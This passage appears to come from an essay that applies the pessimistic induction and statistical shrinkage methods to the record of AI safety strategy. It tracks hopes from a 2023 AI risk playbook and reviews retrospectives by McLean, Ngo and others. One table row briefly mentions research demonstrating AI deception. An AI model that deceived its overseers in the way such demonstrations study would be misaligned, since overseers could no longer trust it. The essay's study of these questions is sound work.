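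In 2002 Marc Lange identified a gap in this kind of reasoning, which he called the turnover fallacy. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, explains it with a company whose ten-member board has changed 240 times in ten years. All of those changes could have been to one seat, with the other nine members serving the whole decade, so a new member can't infer from the turnover alone that most of the board will be gone within a year.

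The same thing can happen with a field's beliefs. Suppose AI safety researchers hold ten strategic claims at any one time. Nine never change, and they replace the tenth 15 times. They will have held 25 claims in all and dropped 15, a failure rate of 60%, yet at any moment at most one of their ten claims would later be dropped. Researchers have replaced their expectations about governments and AI timelines in this way several times since 2022, but they have continued to believe that advanced AI could be very dangerous.

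Lange's remedy is to ask whether most of the theories accepted at a typical past moment were false, rather than what share of all theories ever accepted were false. For AI safety, that means choosing a past date, listing what people believed then, and tracking each belief from that date on, as Ioannidis did with famous medical studies.

Saatsi defends Laudan, who concluded only that a theory's success is not a reliable sign of its truth. Laudan was not predicting that any particular theory would be replaced, so the turnover fallacy does not affect his conclusion. Saatsi's defence also matters for strategy, because a claim that nobody has dropped may never have been tested and could still be wrong.

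### Drawing claims at random

Laudan picked his own examples. Moti Mizrahi later tried to use a random sample instead, drawing theories from reference works such as the *Oxford Dictionary of Biology*, and found that most were still accepted. Ruhmkorff objects in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* that three of Mizrahi's four sources were not primarily historical. Editors have little reason to include theories that biologists dropped long ago in a modern dictionary of biology, so a random sample from it will make science look more reliable than it was.

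AI safety has no complete list of claims from which to draw a sample. Many of the field's opinions exist only in "people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" (McLean, 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety*). A researcher could sample forum posts at random, but most posts influence nobody, and some of the most influential arguments circulated in private documents. Weighting claims by their influence would help, but nobody has measured it.

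Ruhmkorff raises another problem, which a random sample would not solve. Projecting a past failure rate onto the next case assumes that the cases are independent, and rival theories are not. If Hercule Poirot clears his first five suspects, he should not conclude that the sixth is probably innocent. Somebody committed the murder, so each suspect he clears makes the remaining ones more likely to be guilty.

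The same can be true of rival plans. Suppose there are ten possible plans for making AI safe, all equally likely to work, with a 90% chance that exactly one would work and a 10% chance that none would. Each plan then starts with a 9% chance. After nine have failed, the tenth plan's chance has risen to 47%, but the chance that any plan works has fallen from 90% to 47%. Nobody knows the real figures for AI, or even how many plans there are, and people usually think of new ones only after the old ones have failed.

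Ruhmkorff concludes that any pessimism drawn from past failures should apply only to one field or method, as Ioannidis's figures do to medical research. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, similarly argues that a pessimist must show why our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own. Arguments from 2012 about how an AI would behave could not be tested on a capable AI, so their record may be a poor guide to arguments that rest on experiments with current models. It may be a better guide to arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

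### What the retrospectives count

Several people have tried to identify what the field got wrong. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes. McLean's selection was "pseudo-random" and favoured senior people who had varied opinions and backgrounds and were easy to reach. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. One commenter thought the sample leaned towards people who worked for AI companies or were close to Open Philanthropy.

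Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on abstract argument, and eight thought it was too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, since worries about AI safety had helped inspire all three. Three said the field had underestimated public outreach and policy. McLean warns against reading these figures as votes, because interviewees who did not mention a mistake may still have agreed that it was one.

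The complaints also conflict, so a count of alleged mistakes partly measures disagreement among the interviewees. A commenter noticed that the complaints fall into two groups, each apparently aimed at the people making the other. Some interviewees wanted the field to be less extreme and to stop asking for a pause in AI development, while others wanted it to be more independent of the companies and more active in policy.

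A judgment that someone was mistaken can later look wrong. In February 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic criticised Conjecture, another AI safety organization, for opposing proposals he considered sensible, such as responsible scaling policies, as too weak. Two years later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which made Conjecture's objection look stronger.

*Have we already lost?* has a narrower basis. Its author wrote it very quickly in April 2026 and reconstructed the 2024 plan from memory. A commenter replied that this was the plan of people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and not of the whole field. Besides the weakening of voluntary commitments, the essay's disappointments include ambitious research programmes that have not produced major results, a hostile American government, and the concentration of the field's talent in Anthropic. One of its pleasant surprises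 is that practical, improvised methods of aligning current models had worked better than expected.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of McLean's 17 interviewees, makes a more serious charge in a series of essays that began in 2026. *What just happened?* argues that researchers set out to make progress on safety faster than on AI's abilities, but advanced its abilities faster instead. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop it, and the company then used it in ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo points out that in OpenAI's own tests, people preferred a small model trained with the method to one over 100 times larger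 that lacked it.

Ngo's history is detailed, but it is one insider's selection of events, and he had not checked it with most of the people he discusses. It also cannot show what would have happened if the field had made different choices. One reader suggested that improving AI's abilities was much easier than making it safe. If so, the field may not have had a better option.

Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who joined these debates early, replied that Ngo gave too little weight to how bad people generally are at strategy and philosophy. His main example was MIRI's plan for a small team to build a friendly AI. He found more examples while searching for his own name in the comments on Karnofsky's 2012 critique. Searching this way is useful for finding mistakes, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first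 step was theoretical research.

Even a high failure rate among accepted arguments would not prove Dai's point. Saatsi describes Peter Lewis's objection that most accepted theories can be false even if scientists are good at rejecting false ones, provided false theories are common enough to begin with. Suppose people in AI safety hear 1,000 strategic arguments, of which 50 are sound. They accept 40 of the sound ones and reject 90% of the rest, which lets 95 bad arguments through. About 70% of the arguments they accept are then wrong, although their judgment is quite good. Saatsi doubts that anyone could define the full set of rejected theories, and the same doubt applies to rejected arguments.

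Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, told McLean that most of what people in the field do is probably a mistake. He said most of it did not seem massively mistaken, only about three times worse than what they would have done if they had understood the situation better. That counts mostly as shrinkage, not reversal, under the four outcomes used for medical claims.

### What the field got right

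The field's successes are as easy to list as its failures. In 2015 a small group argued that AI would become one of the most important technologies in the world, when most computer scientists, investors and journalists paid little attention. One journalist who criticised them then wrote in 2026 that he had been completely wrong and now takes their stranger predictions much more seriously. He also praised Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford for their forecasts of AI in 2025, which were accurate except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

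Despite his criticism, Ngo says events have vindicated two of Christiano's main predictions. Christiano expected AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and thought developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up known methods, without a new theory of intelligence.

Most of these successes are predictions about AI itself. A sceptical reader replying to the journalist accepted that the field had been right about how fast AI would progress but saw little evidence that its work had made AI safer. Someone can be right that a technology will matter and wrong about what to do, which is a reason to keep separate reversal rates for factual claims about AI and for advice. However, the field has also made large factual errors, such as about the speed of algorithmic progress.

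### Fifteen hopes from 2023

Lange's remedy requires a list written before the outcomes were known. One candidate is Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, published in June 2023. It recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. For each, it describes how modest and large successes might help. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

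The table follows 15 of these hopes to December 2026. The last column gives a different outcome where a reasonable person could choose one.

| Hope in 2023 | Outcome | Reason | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several leading companies adopt a voluntary standard for dangerous capabilities | Upheld | Anthropic and at least 11 others have one | Shrunk |
| Companies that refuse lose staff and customers | Unresolved | No clear sign of a penalty | Reversed |
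| Even a loose standard makes companies work harder on safety | Upheld | Anthropic built weapons filters to meet its policy | |
| Standards create a profession of evaluators and auditors | Upheld | Outside groups such as METR now assess companies | |
| Governments copy the standards into law | Upheld | California, New York and the EU drew on them | |
| Official standards are much harder to evade | Shrunk | State laws require published frameworks but would not stop a dangerous model | Reversed |
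| The US government enforces standards abroad | Unresolved | It has not done so, but still could | Reversed |
| A careful company makes a lot of money and supports safety work | Upheld | Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year | |
| Other companies copy its practices | Shrunk | Many of the copied policies are weaker | |
| It barely speeds up AI, because it releases nothing more advanced than its rivals do | Reversed | Anthropic competes for the lead | Unresolved |
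| Its staff become influential in government and other companies | Unresolved | Hard to trace | |
| Good security makes it hard for a state to steal a powerful model | Unresolved | Karnofsky now doubts that full protection is possible in time without a pause | Reversed |
| A convincing demonstration of AI deception strengthens the case for standards | Unresolved | Demonstrations exist, but their effect on policy is unclear | |
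| Modest progress in supervising AI makes training much more accurate | Unresolved | No agreed measure | |
| Interpretability research can use huge numbers of automated researchers | Unresolved | Too early to judge | |

Five claims were upheld, two were shrunk, one was reversed and seven are unresolved. Of the eight settled claims, one was reversed (12.5%), and three were either reversed or shrunk (37.5%).

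The only reversal among the seven settled claims is debatable. Karnofsky wrote that a careful company could limit its effect on the race by not releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had. Anthropic did not stick to this, so one can say either that the hope failed or that nobody tried the approach. On the second reading, none of the seven claims was reversed. If this case and the four doubtful ones marked "Reversed" in the last column all count as reversals, the rate is five in eleven, or 45%. The reversal rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 45%, even if everyone agrees on the facts in the table.

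### From a count to a range

Even if everybody agreed on the outcomes, a small number of cases would leave much uncertainty about the underlying rate. We can quantify this uncertainty with the beta-binomial method. Let r be the unknown rate. Suppose we start with a flat prior, which treats every value of r from 0% to 100% as equally likely before we see any cases.

If each of n claims independently has a chance r of being reversed, the chance of exactly k reversals is C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of n. Suppose a larger study found 6 reversals in 15 settled claims. If the true rate were 40%, the chance of getting exactly that result would be 21%. It would be 4% if the true rate were 20%, and 0.2% if it were 10%.

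Repeating this for every value of r produces a curve that peaks at 40%. Because the prior was flat, scaling the curve so that the area under it is 1 gives the probability distribution of r after the count. This is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its average is (k + 1) / (n + 2), here 7/17 or 41%, which is also the chance that the next claim of the same kind will be reversed. Cutting off 2.5% of the area at each end leaves a 95% range of about 20% to 65%.

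The next table applies the method to the playbook.

| How the doubtful cases count | Failures among settled claims | Average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcomes, reversals only | 1 of 8 | 20% | 3–48% |
| Anthropic's part in the race unresolved | 0 of 7 | 11% | 0–37% |
| Four more cases reversed | 5 of 11 | 46% | 21–72% |
| Main outcomes, reversed or shrunk | 3 of 8 | 40% | 14–70% |

With so few cases, the flat prior noticeably shifts the estimates, from 12.5% to 20% in the first row. The ranges include most of the failure rates found in medicine and social science, so the playbook cannot show whether AI safety does better or worse than those fields. Every range in the table ends below 75%, which is evidence against the view that nearly all of the field's strategic ideas turn out to be backwards.

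### Errors that the range leaves out

The 95% range accounts only for sampling error. Using a list from 2023 reduces the bias towards memorable failures but does not remove it. Somebody still has to choose the list, decide which sentences count as claims, and judge the outcomes with hindsight. If several people did this independently, following written rules, comparing their results would at least show how much they disagreed.

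The wording of the playbook probably makes the reversal rate too low. Karnofsky deliberately chose work where "some success with them helps a little", and he mostly wrote that things could happen or seemed plausible. Hopes worded this way can be scaled back almost indefinitely without counting as reversed. They are also less confident than the claims strategists usually have to judge, so their record may not apply to claims that a policy *will* work.

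Seven of the 15 hopes are unresolved, and several depend on AI systems or government decisions that may be years away. The final reversal rate could be anywhere from 1 in 15 (7%), if none of the seven is reversed, to 8 in 15 (53%), if all of them are. Claims that settle early may also differ from the rest. It took only a few years to see whether companies would publish safety policies, but it may take much longer to learn whether those policies prevent a disaster.

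The hopes also share causes, which makes the true uncertainty larger than it appears in the table. Most of the settled ones depend on Anthropic's success or on the spread of its safety policy, so one different decision at a single company could have changed several outcomes. A standard correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the eight settled claims carry about as much information as two or three independent ones.

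A better estimate would need many more claims from many authors, ideally dated and given probabilities when they were made. If the true rate were around 30%, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 80 settled, independent claims.

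## The mathematics of shrinking an estimate

Statisticians use a shrinkage formula to calculate how far to lower a particular estimate that looks too good. The formula requires the estimate, its likely error and a prior, so even an exact reversal rate would not be enough on its own.

### One estimate and one prior

Suppose researchers test a new teaching method and estimate that it raises exam scores by 4 points. Experience with many earlier methods suggests that true effects follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. This distribution is the prior. The test has a standard error of 2 points, so estimates from repeated tests of the same method would scatter around its true effect with a standard deviation of 2 points.

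If t is the spread of true effects, s is the standard error and x is the estimate, the average of the posterior distribution is

x × t² / (t² + s²).

The formula is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. Here the prior's weight is 1/1² = 1 and the estimate's weight is 1/2² = 0.25. The average is (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 4) / 1.25 = 0.8, so the apparent gain of 4 points shrinks to 0.8.

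The posterior is also normal, with a variance of t²s² / (t² + s²). In the example the variance is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.89, which leaves about a 19% chance that the method lowers scores. Yet the original estimate was two standard errors from zero, so it would be statistically significant in a conventional test.

The next table keeps the estimate at 4 points and the spread of true effects at 1, but changes the standard error.

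| Standard error | Shrinkage factor | Shrunken estimate | Chance that the true effect is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.2 | Almost none |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 40% |

The prior does not have to be centred on zero. If earlier methods had raised scores by 1 point on average, the estimate in the example would shrink towards 1 and end at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

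### Errors of size and sign

An estimate can be too large or have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. They assume a true effect size, then ask how often a statistically significant result would have the wrong sign and how much it would overstate the effect on average.

Their main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-percentage-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research on the sex ratio at birth had found differences of around 1 point, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true effect of attractiveness to be well below that.

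| True difference (percentage points) | Chance that a significant result has the wrong sign | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 77 times |
| 0.3 | about 40% | 25 times |
| 1.0 | 19% | 8 times |

In a study of this size, only a difference of about 6.5 points or more could be significant. If the true difference was 1 point, any significant result had to be at least six times too large. In a well-powered study, with an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, significant results overstate that effect by only 12% on average and almost never have the wrong sign.

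People sometimes reverse this reasoning and treat a significant result as proof that the study had high power, or that the effect is as large as the study's designers hoped. *Monthly Archives* (2026), from a blog on the philosophy of statistics, compares this mistake to hearing a fire alarm and concluding that the house is probably fully ablaze, because a fully ablaze house would very probably set off the alarm.

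*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures are less useful than their supporters think. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size and adjusting the estimate for bias. Shrinkage is one such adjustment. Both approaches need outside information about plausible effects, and a bad guess about those effects would make either one unreliable.

### Why selection makes shrinkage necessary

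An unbiased estimate can still need shrinking, as van Zwet and Cator (2020) explain in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. Textbooks call the raw estimate unbiased because, if researchers test one teaching method again and again, the estimates average out to its true effect. But if they test many methods once each and look only at those with an estimate of 4, the true effects of those methods average 0.8. Readers are nearly always in the second situation, because they know the estimate but not the true effect.

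Selecting significant results makes the raw estimates worse. In the teaching example, about 8% of tests would be significant. Their raw estimates would average 4.8 points in size, while the true effects would average about 1.1. The shrunken estimates would average just under 1.0, slightly too low.

Van Zwet and Cator proved that this pattern is general. When researchers keep only estimates above some threshold, the average overstatement grows as the true effect gets smaller, as the standard error gets larger, and as the threshold rises. Relative to the true effect, the overstatement is always larger in studies with lower power. Demanding stronger evidence before publishing can therefore make the published effects more exaggerated, because a stricter threshold lowers power. The bias of the shrunken estimate, by contrast, disappears as the threshold rises if the prior is right.

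Selection is common in practice. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical literature published between 1976 and 2019 and found strikingly few just short of statistical significance.

Shrinkage does not correct for every kind of selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases from online product tests. The simple formula needs no further correction when a company tests many different changes once each and launches the winners, but it shrinks too little when the company tests a single change many times and counts only the successful tests. Suppose the researchers had tested the same teaching method ten times and reported only the best result, a gain of 4 points. A reader who knew this should expect a true gain of about 0.4 points, half of what the simple formula gives.

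### A prior learned from 23,747 trials

The formula needs a value for t, the spread of true effects, which nobody observes directly. But researchers can estimate it from past studies, because the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the errors. If the estimates for many teaching methods have a variance of 5, and each has an error variance of 4, the true effects must have a variance of about 1.

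van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, applied this idea to 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane Database. They divided each trial's main estimate by its standard error to get a z-value, which puts trials of very different treatments on one scale. A z-value is the true effect divided by the standard error (the signal-to-noise ratio) plus random noise with a variance of 1.

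No single normal curve fitted the z-values, so the model is a mixture of four, all centred on zero. Subtracting 1 from the variance of each curve removed the noise and left the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios. The standard deviation of the narrowest curve, which covers 32% of trials, fell from 1.19 to 0.64. That of the widest, which covers 7%, fell only from 5.65 to 5.56. The resulting mixture is the prior for a new trial.

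With this prior, the formula shrinks a just-significant estimate (a z-value of 1.96) to about 63% of its size. Larger estimates shrink less because they are more likely to come from the widest curve. An estimate with a z-value of 4 keeps about 81% of its size, and one with a z-value of 6 keeps about 90%. According to van Zwet and colleagues, the typical just-significant trial overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7.

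They estimate that half of the trials had at most a 13% chance of detecting the true effect, although most researchers plan for 80% or 90%. They do not conclude that the planning was faulty, because researchers plan trials to detect a benefit that would matter to patients, and most treatments turn out to have a smaller effect.

The amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the reference class. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) fitted a prior to 178 placebo-controlled trials in phase 3, the last stage of testing before approval. A just-significant estimate in these trials keeps about 87% of its size, compared with 63% in the database as a whole. Treatments that reach phase 3 have usually passed earlier tests, and the trials tend to be large, so applying the general prior to them would shrink their estimates too much.

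The Cochrane prior could also shrink new estimates too little. The method takes the trials in the database as they are, so if disappointing trials are missing, the prior includes too many large effects.

### What the method predicts for replications

A prior for true effects also gives the chance that a repeated study will succeed. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) calculates this chance for 23,551 Cochrane trials, grouped by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. It counts a replication as successful if a trial of the same size finds a significant result in the same direction.

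| P-value of the first trial | Median overstatement | Chance that the direction is right | Chance of successful replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 times | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 times | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 times | 98% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 times | 99% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 times | Almost 100% | 86% |

A trial with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed when repeated at the same size, although the direction of its estimated effect is probably right. Most such failures would come from low power and an inflated first estimate. The large replication projects in social science used bigger samples than the original studies, so their replication rates are not directly comparable with these percentages.

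Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, tested a similar method against real replications in economics, psychology and social science. The method used only the original studies' results and the replications' sample sizes. Across 70 studies, it was about as accurate as prediction markets, with an average Brier score of 0.216 compared with their 0.220. It did better than the markets in economics and worse in social science, and it is far cheaper.

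Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating at the original sample size in experimental economics, 22% in psychology, and 10% among social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Publication bias does not explain these low figures. If journals select papers by p-value, they treat all papers with a p-value of 0.05 alike, so selection cannot change what share of them are sound.

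A failed replication of the same size is also weaker evidence against a finding than it looks. For an economics finding with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A successful replication lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because failure is likely even when a modest effect exists.

### Choosing the best of ten

A similar bias appears when someone compares several options and picks the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased. Suppose ten projects are all worth zero, and an analyst measures each with a standard error of 1. By chance alone, the highest estimate will average 1.54.

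| Number of options, all truly worth zero | Average estimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers options of unequal value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

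The overstatement is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the option that looks best then tends to be the best. Smith and Winkler at first overstated this reduction. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, they reported an average disappointment of 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised that figure to 0.54 after a reader, Tim Nieman, noticed a problem. For options two standard errors apart, it raised the figure from 0.05 to 0.21.

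Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If the estimates for every plan to develop an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess raises or lowers them all together, so choosing the highest adds less bias.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the choice itself may still be a good one, and that the mistake is to believe its estimate. If all the options have the same prior and the same standard error, shrinkage lowers every estimate by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, but the ranking can change if the standard errors differ. For example, if true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an option estimated at 4 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while an option estimated at 2 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 1.0 and is the better choice.

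Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by the shrunken estimates, which removes the average disappointment if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from. He proposes deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still achieve it. This needs no prior, but the choice depends on what the analyst counts as good enough.

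### Extreme estimates and the shape of the tails

With a normal prior and normal errors, the formula shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. If t and s are both 1, an estimate of 2 becomes 1 and an estimate of 10 becomes 5. The second result is strange, because a true effect of 5 would be five standard deviations from the prior mean and five standard errors from the estimate. If a study actually produced an estimate of 10, one of the two normality assumptions is probably wrong.

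The right response depends on which assumption is more likely to fail, and therefore on how often each of the two distributions produces extreme values (its tails). The table compares three cases. The first uses normal distributions with t and s equal to 1. In the second, one true effect in ten comes from a group with a spread of 10 instead of 1. In the third, the true effects are distributed as in the first, but one measurement in ten has a standard error of 10.

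| Raw estimate | Ordinary effects and errors | Some huge effects | Some huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

An estimate of 2 fits ordinary effects and errors well, so the exceptions hardly matter. An estimate of 10 is about seven standard deviations from what an ordinary effect and error would produce together, so it almost certainly involves one of the exceptions. If huge effects are the only exceptions, the formula multiplies the estimate by 100/101, which reduces it only to 9.9. If huge errors are the only exceptions, the factor is 1/101 and the estimate drops to 0.1, so a dramatic result is then worse evidence of a large effect than a modest one.

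Now suppose that one effect in ten and one measurement error in ten are exceptional, independently of each other. After an estimate of 10, there is a 48% chance that only the effect is exceptional, which puts the true effect at about 9.9, and a 48% chance that only the error is, which puts it at about 0.1. There is a 5% chance that both are. The true effect still averages 5, as in the ordinary case, but it is now unlikely to be near 5. Checking whether something went wrong with the measurement would be very valuable, because it could move the estimate almost all the way to 10 or to zero.

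*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the use of heavy-tailed distributions for this problem to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, and the formal theory to papers by Dawid, Hill and O'Hagan in the 1970s. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews this work, including proofs that as the prior and the data move further apart, a suitable model ends up rejecting whichever has the heavier tail. The proofs cover fairly simple models, and O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that they do not yet extend to the complex ones statisticians routinely use.

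Medical statisticians use the idea when they borrow information from earlier trials. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) recommends adding a wide, vague component to the prior, weighted by the probability that the earlier trials are irrelevant to the new one. If the new data conflict with the earlier data, most of the weight shifts to the vague component.

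Some fields do seem to have rare, huge effects. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied how companies should run A/B tests, which randomly show users different versions of a product. They found that a few large experiments work best when most of the gains come from typical improvements, but that testing many ideas in smaller experiments is better when most come from rare, unpredictable successes. A small experiment is noisier, but it can still reveal an effect many times its standard error.

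Large errors also occur. A standard error measures only chance variation, and leaves out coding mistakes, fraud and hidden differences between the groups. Hidden differences probably explain why the observational study of hormone therapy was misleading.

Telling whether an extreme estimate reflects a large true effect or a large error requires repeated measurements with independent errors. The Cochrane method assumes that errors are normal, so it counts every extreme z-value as evidence that large true effects exist. If some of those values came from badly run trials, the method shrinks extreme results too little. Most of the very large first effects in medicine became considerably smaller once later trials were added, so at least in that group, much of the extremity was error.

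### Combining a global factor with local ones

Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, designed their 2026 method for a company that runs thousands of experiments, a few of which have unusually large effects. It starts with a global value of t² learned from past experiments, as in the simple formula. It then replaces t² for each experiment with

(x² + t²) / 4,

so the assumed spread of true effects grows with the size of the estimate. With t and s equal to 1, an estimate of 10 gets a prior variance of 25.25 and a shrinkage factor of 25.25 / 26.25, or 0.96.

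| Raw estimate | Global factor only | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

The hybrid method shrinks small estimates more than the global method does and large ones less, and the two agree at an estimate of about 1.7. As estimates get more extreme, the amount the hybrid method subtracts falls towards zero, whereas the global method always subtracts half the estimate.

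In simulations with normally distributed true effects and a correct prior, the global method was the most accurate. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it did worse than the raw estimates, while the hybrid method still did better than them.

Mudd and colleagues also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had run twice, using the first result to predict the second. Compared with the raw estimates, global shrinkage lowered the average error by 12% and the hybrid method lowered it by 21%. The global method shrank the estimates for the most successful experiments too much, which suggests that some of Meta's product changes had unusually large effects.

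The hybrid method uses each estimate to help choose its own prior, so an extreme estimate helps select a prior that shrinks it less. That works when the largest estimates mostly reflect large true effects, as they seem to have done in Meta's randomized experiments. In a field where the largest estimates mostly come from mistakes, the method would leave the worst estimates almost unchanged.

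## How far to update on a striking new argument

The shrinkage formula requires a standard error, which strategic arguments lack. A listener can still estimate how likely an argument is to contain a mistake, and decide what to believe if it does.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but its authors may have made a mistake that nobody has noticed. For any claim X, the overall probability is

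P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

P(X | sound) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X | flawed) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

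Strategic arguments usually have less extreme conclusions but are much more likely to contain mistakes. Suppose someone argues that a policy is harmful. If the argument is sound, there is a 90% chance that the policy does harm. If it is flawed, the listener returns to an earlier estimate of 30%. With a 60% chance that the argument is sound, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 66%. With a 40% chance, it is 54%. An argument that is probably flawed can therefore still raise the listener's estimate substantially, because finding a flaw in it would not show that the policy is safe.

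A long argument can easily contain a mistake even if each step looks sound. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis that took about 30 steps to conclude that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a chance of less than two in a billion per year of destroying the Earth. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis estimated. Strategic plans that rest on several assumptions, such as the 2024 plan for buying time, have the same weakness.

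An argument can go wrong in its background theory, its simplified model of the situation, or its calculation. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, understood the physics but left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In an argument about AI companies, the theory might be that companies put profit first, the model might be a race between two of them, and the calculation would be the inference that whoever pauses loses. Readers who check only the inference will miss errors in the model, such as the omitted lithium reactions.

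A second argument helps if it could be right even when the first is wrong. Suppose you would put the chance that a policy is harmful at 90% given at least one sound argument, and at 30% otherwise. If two independent arguments that it is harmful each have a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that both are flawed is 16%. The overall estimate is then about 80%, up from 66% with only one of the arguments. If the two share a doubtful premise, the second adds much less.

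### Why a reversal rate is not the chance of a flaw

A reversal rate from medicine or psychology doesn't measure P(flawed), because it counts false conclusions, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. One particle collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety analysis. The analysis had treated the long survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a world that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held.

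A sound argument can also have a false conclusion, since its premises may make the conclusion only probable, and a conclusion that was true at first can become false as circumstances change. In the policy example, the conclusion is false 10% of the time when the argument is sound and 70% of the time when it is flawed. The reversal rate for arguments of this kind is therefore

0.1 × P(sound) + 0.7 × P(flawed).

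If 40% of such conclusions are reversed, a new conclusion of the same kind has a 60% chance of being true. The share of flawed arguments must be higher than 40%, at half, because some flawed arguments reach true conclusions. Using 40% as the chance of a flaw would give 66%, because the formula would count those true conclusions twice.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky made an influential case for discounting arguments while running GiveWell. Some donors were estimating the good each charity did per dollar by multiplying rough guesses together, then giving to the charity with the highest estimate. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he objected that this method gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement.

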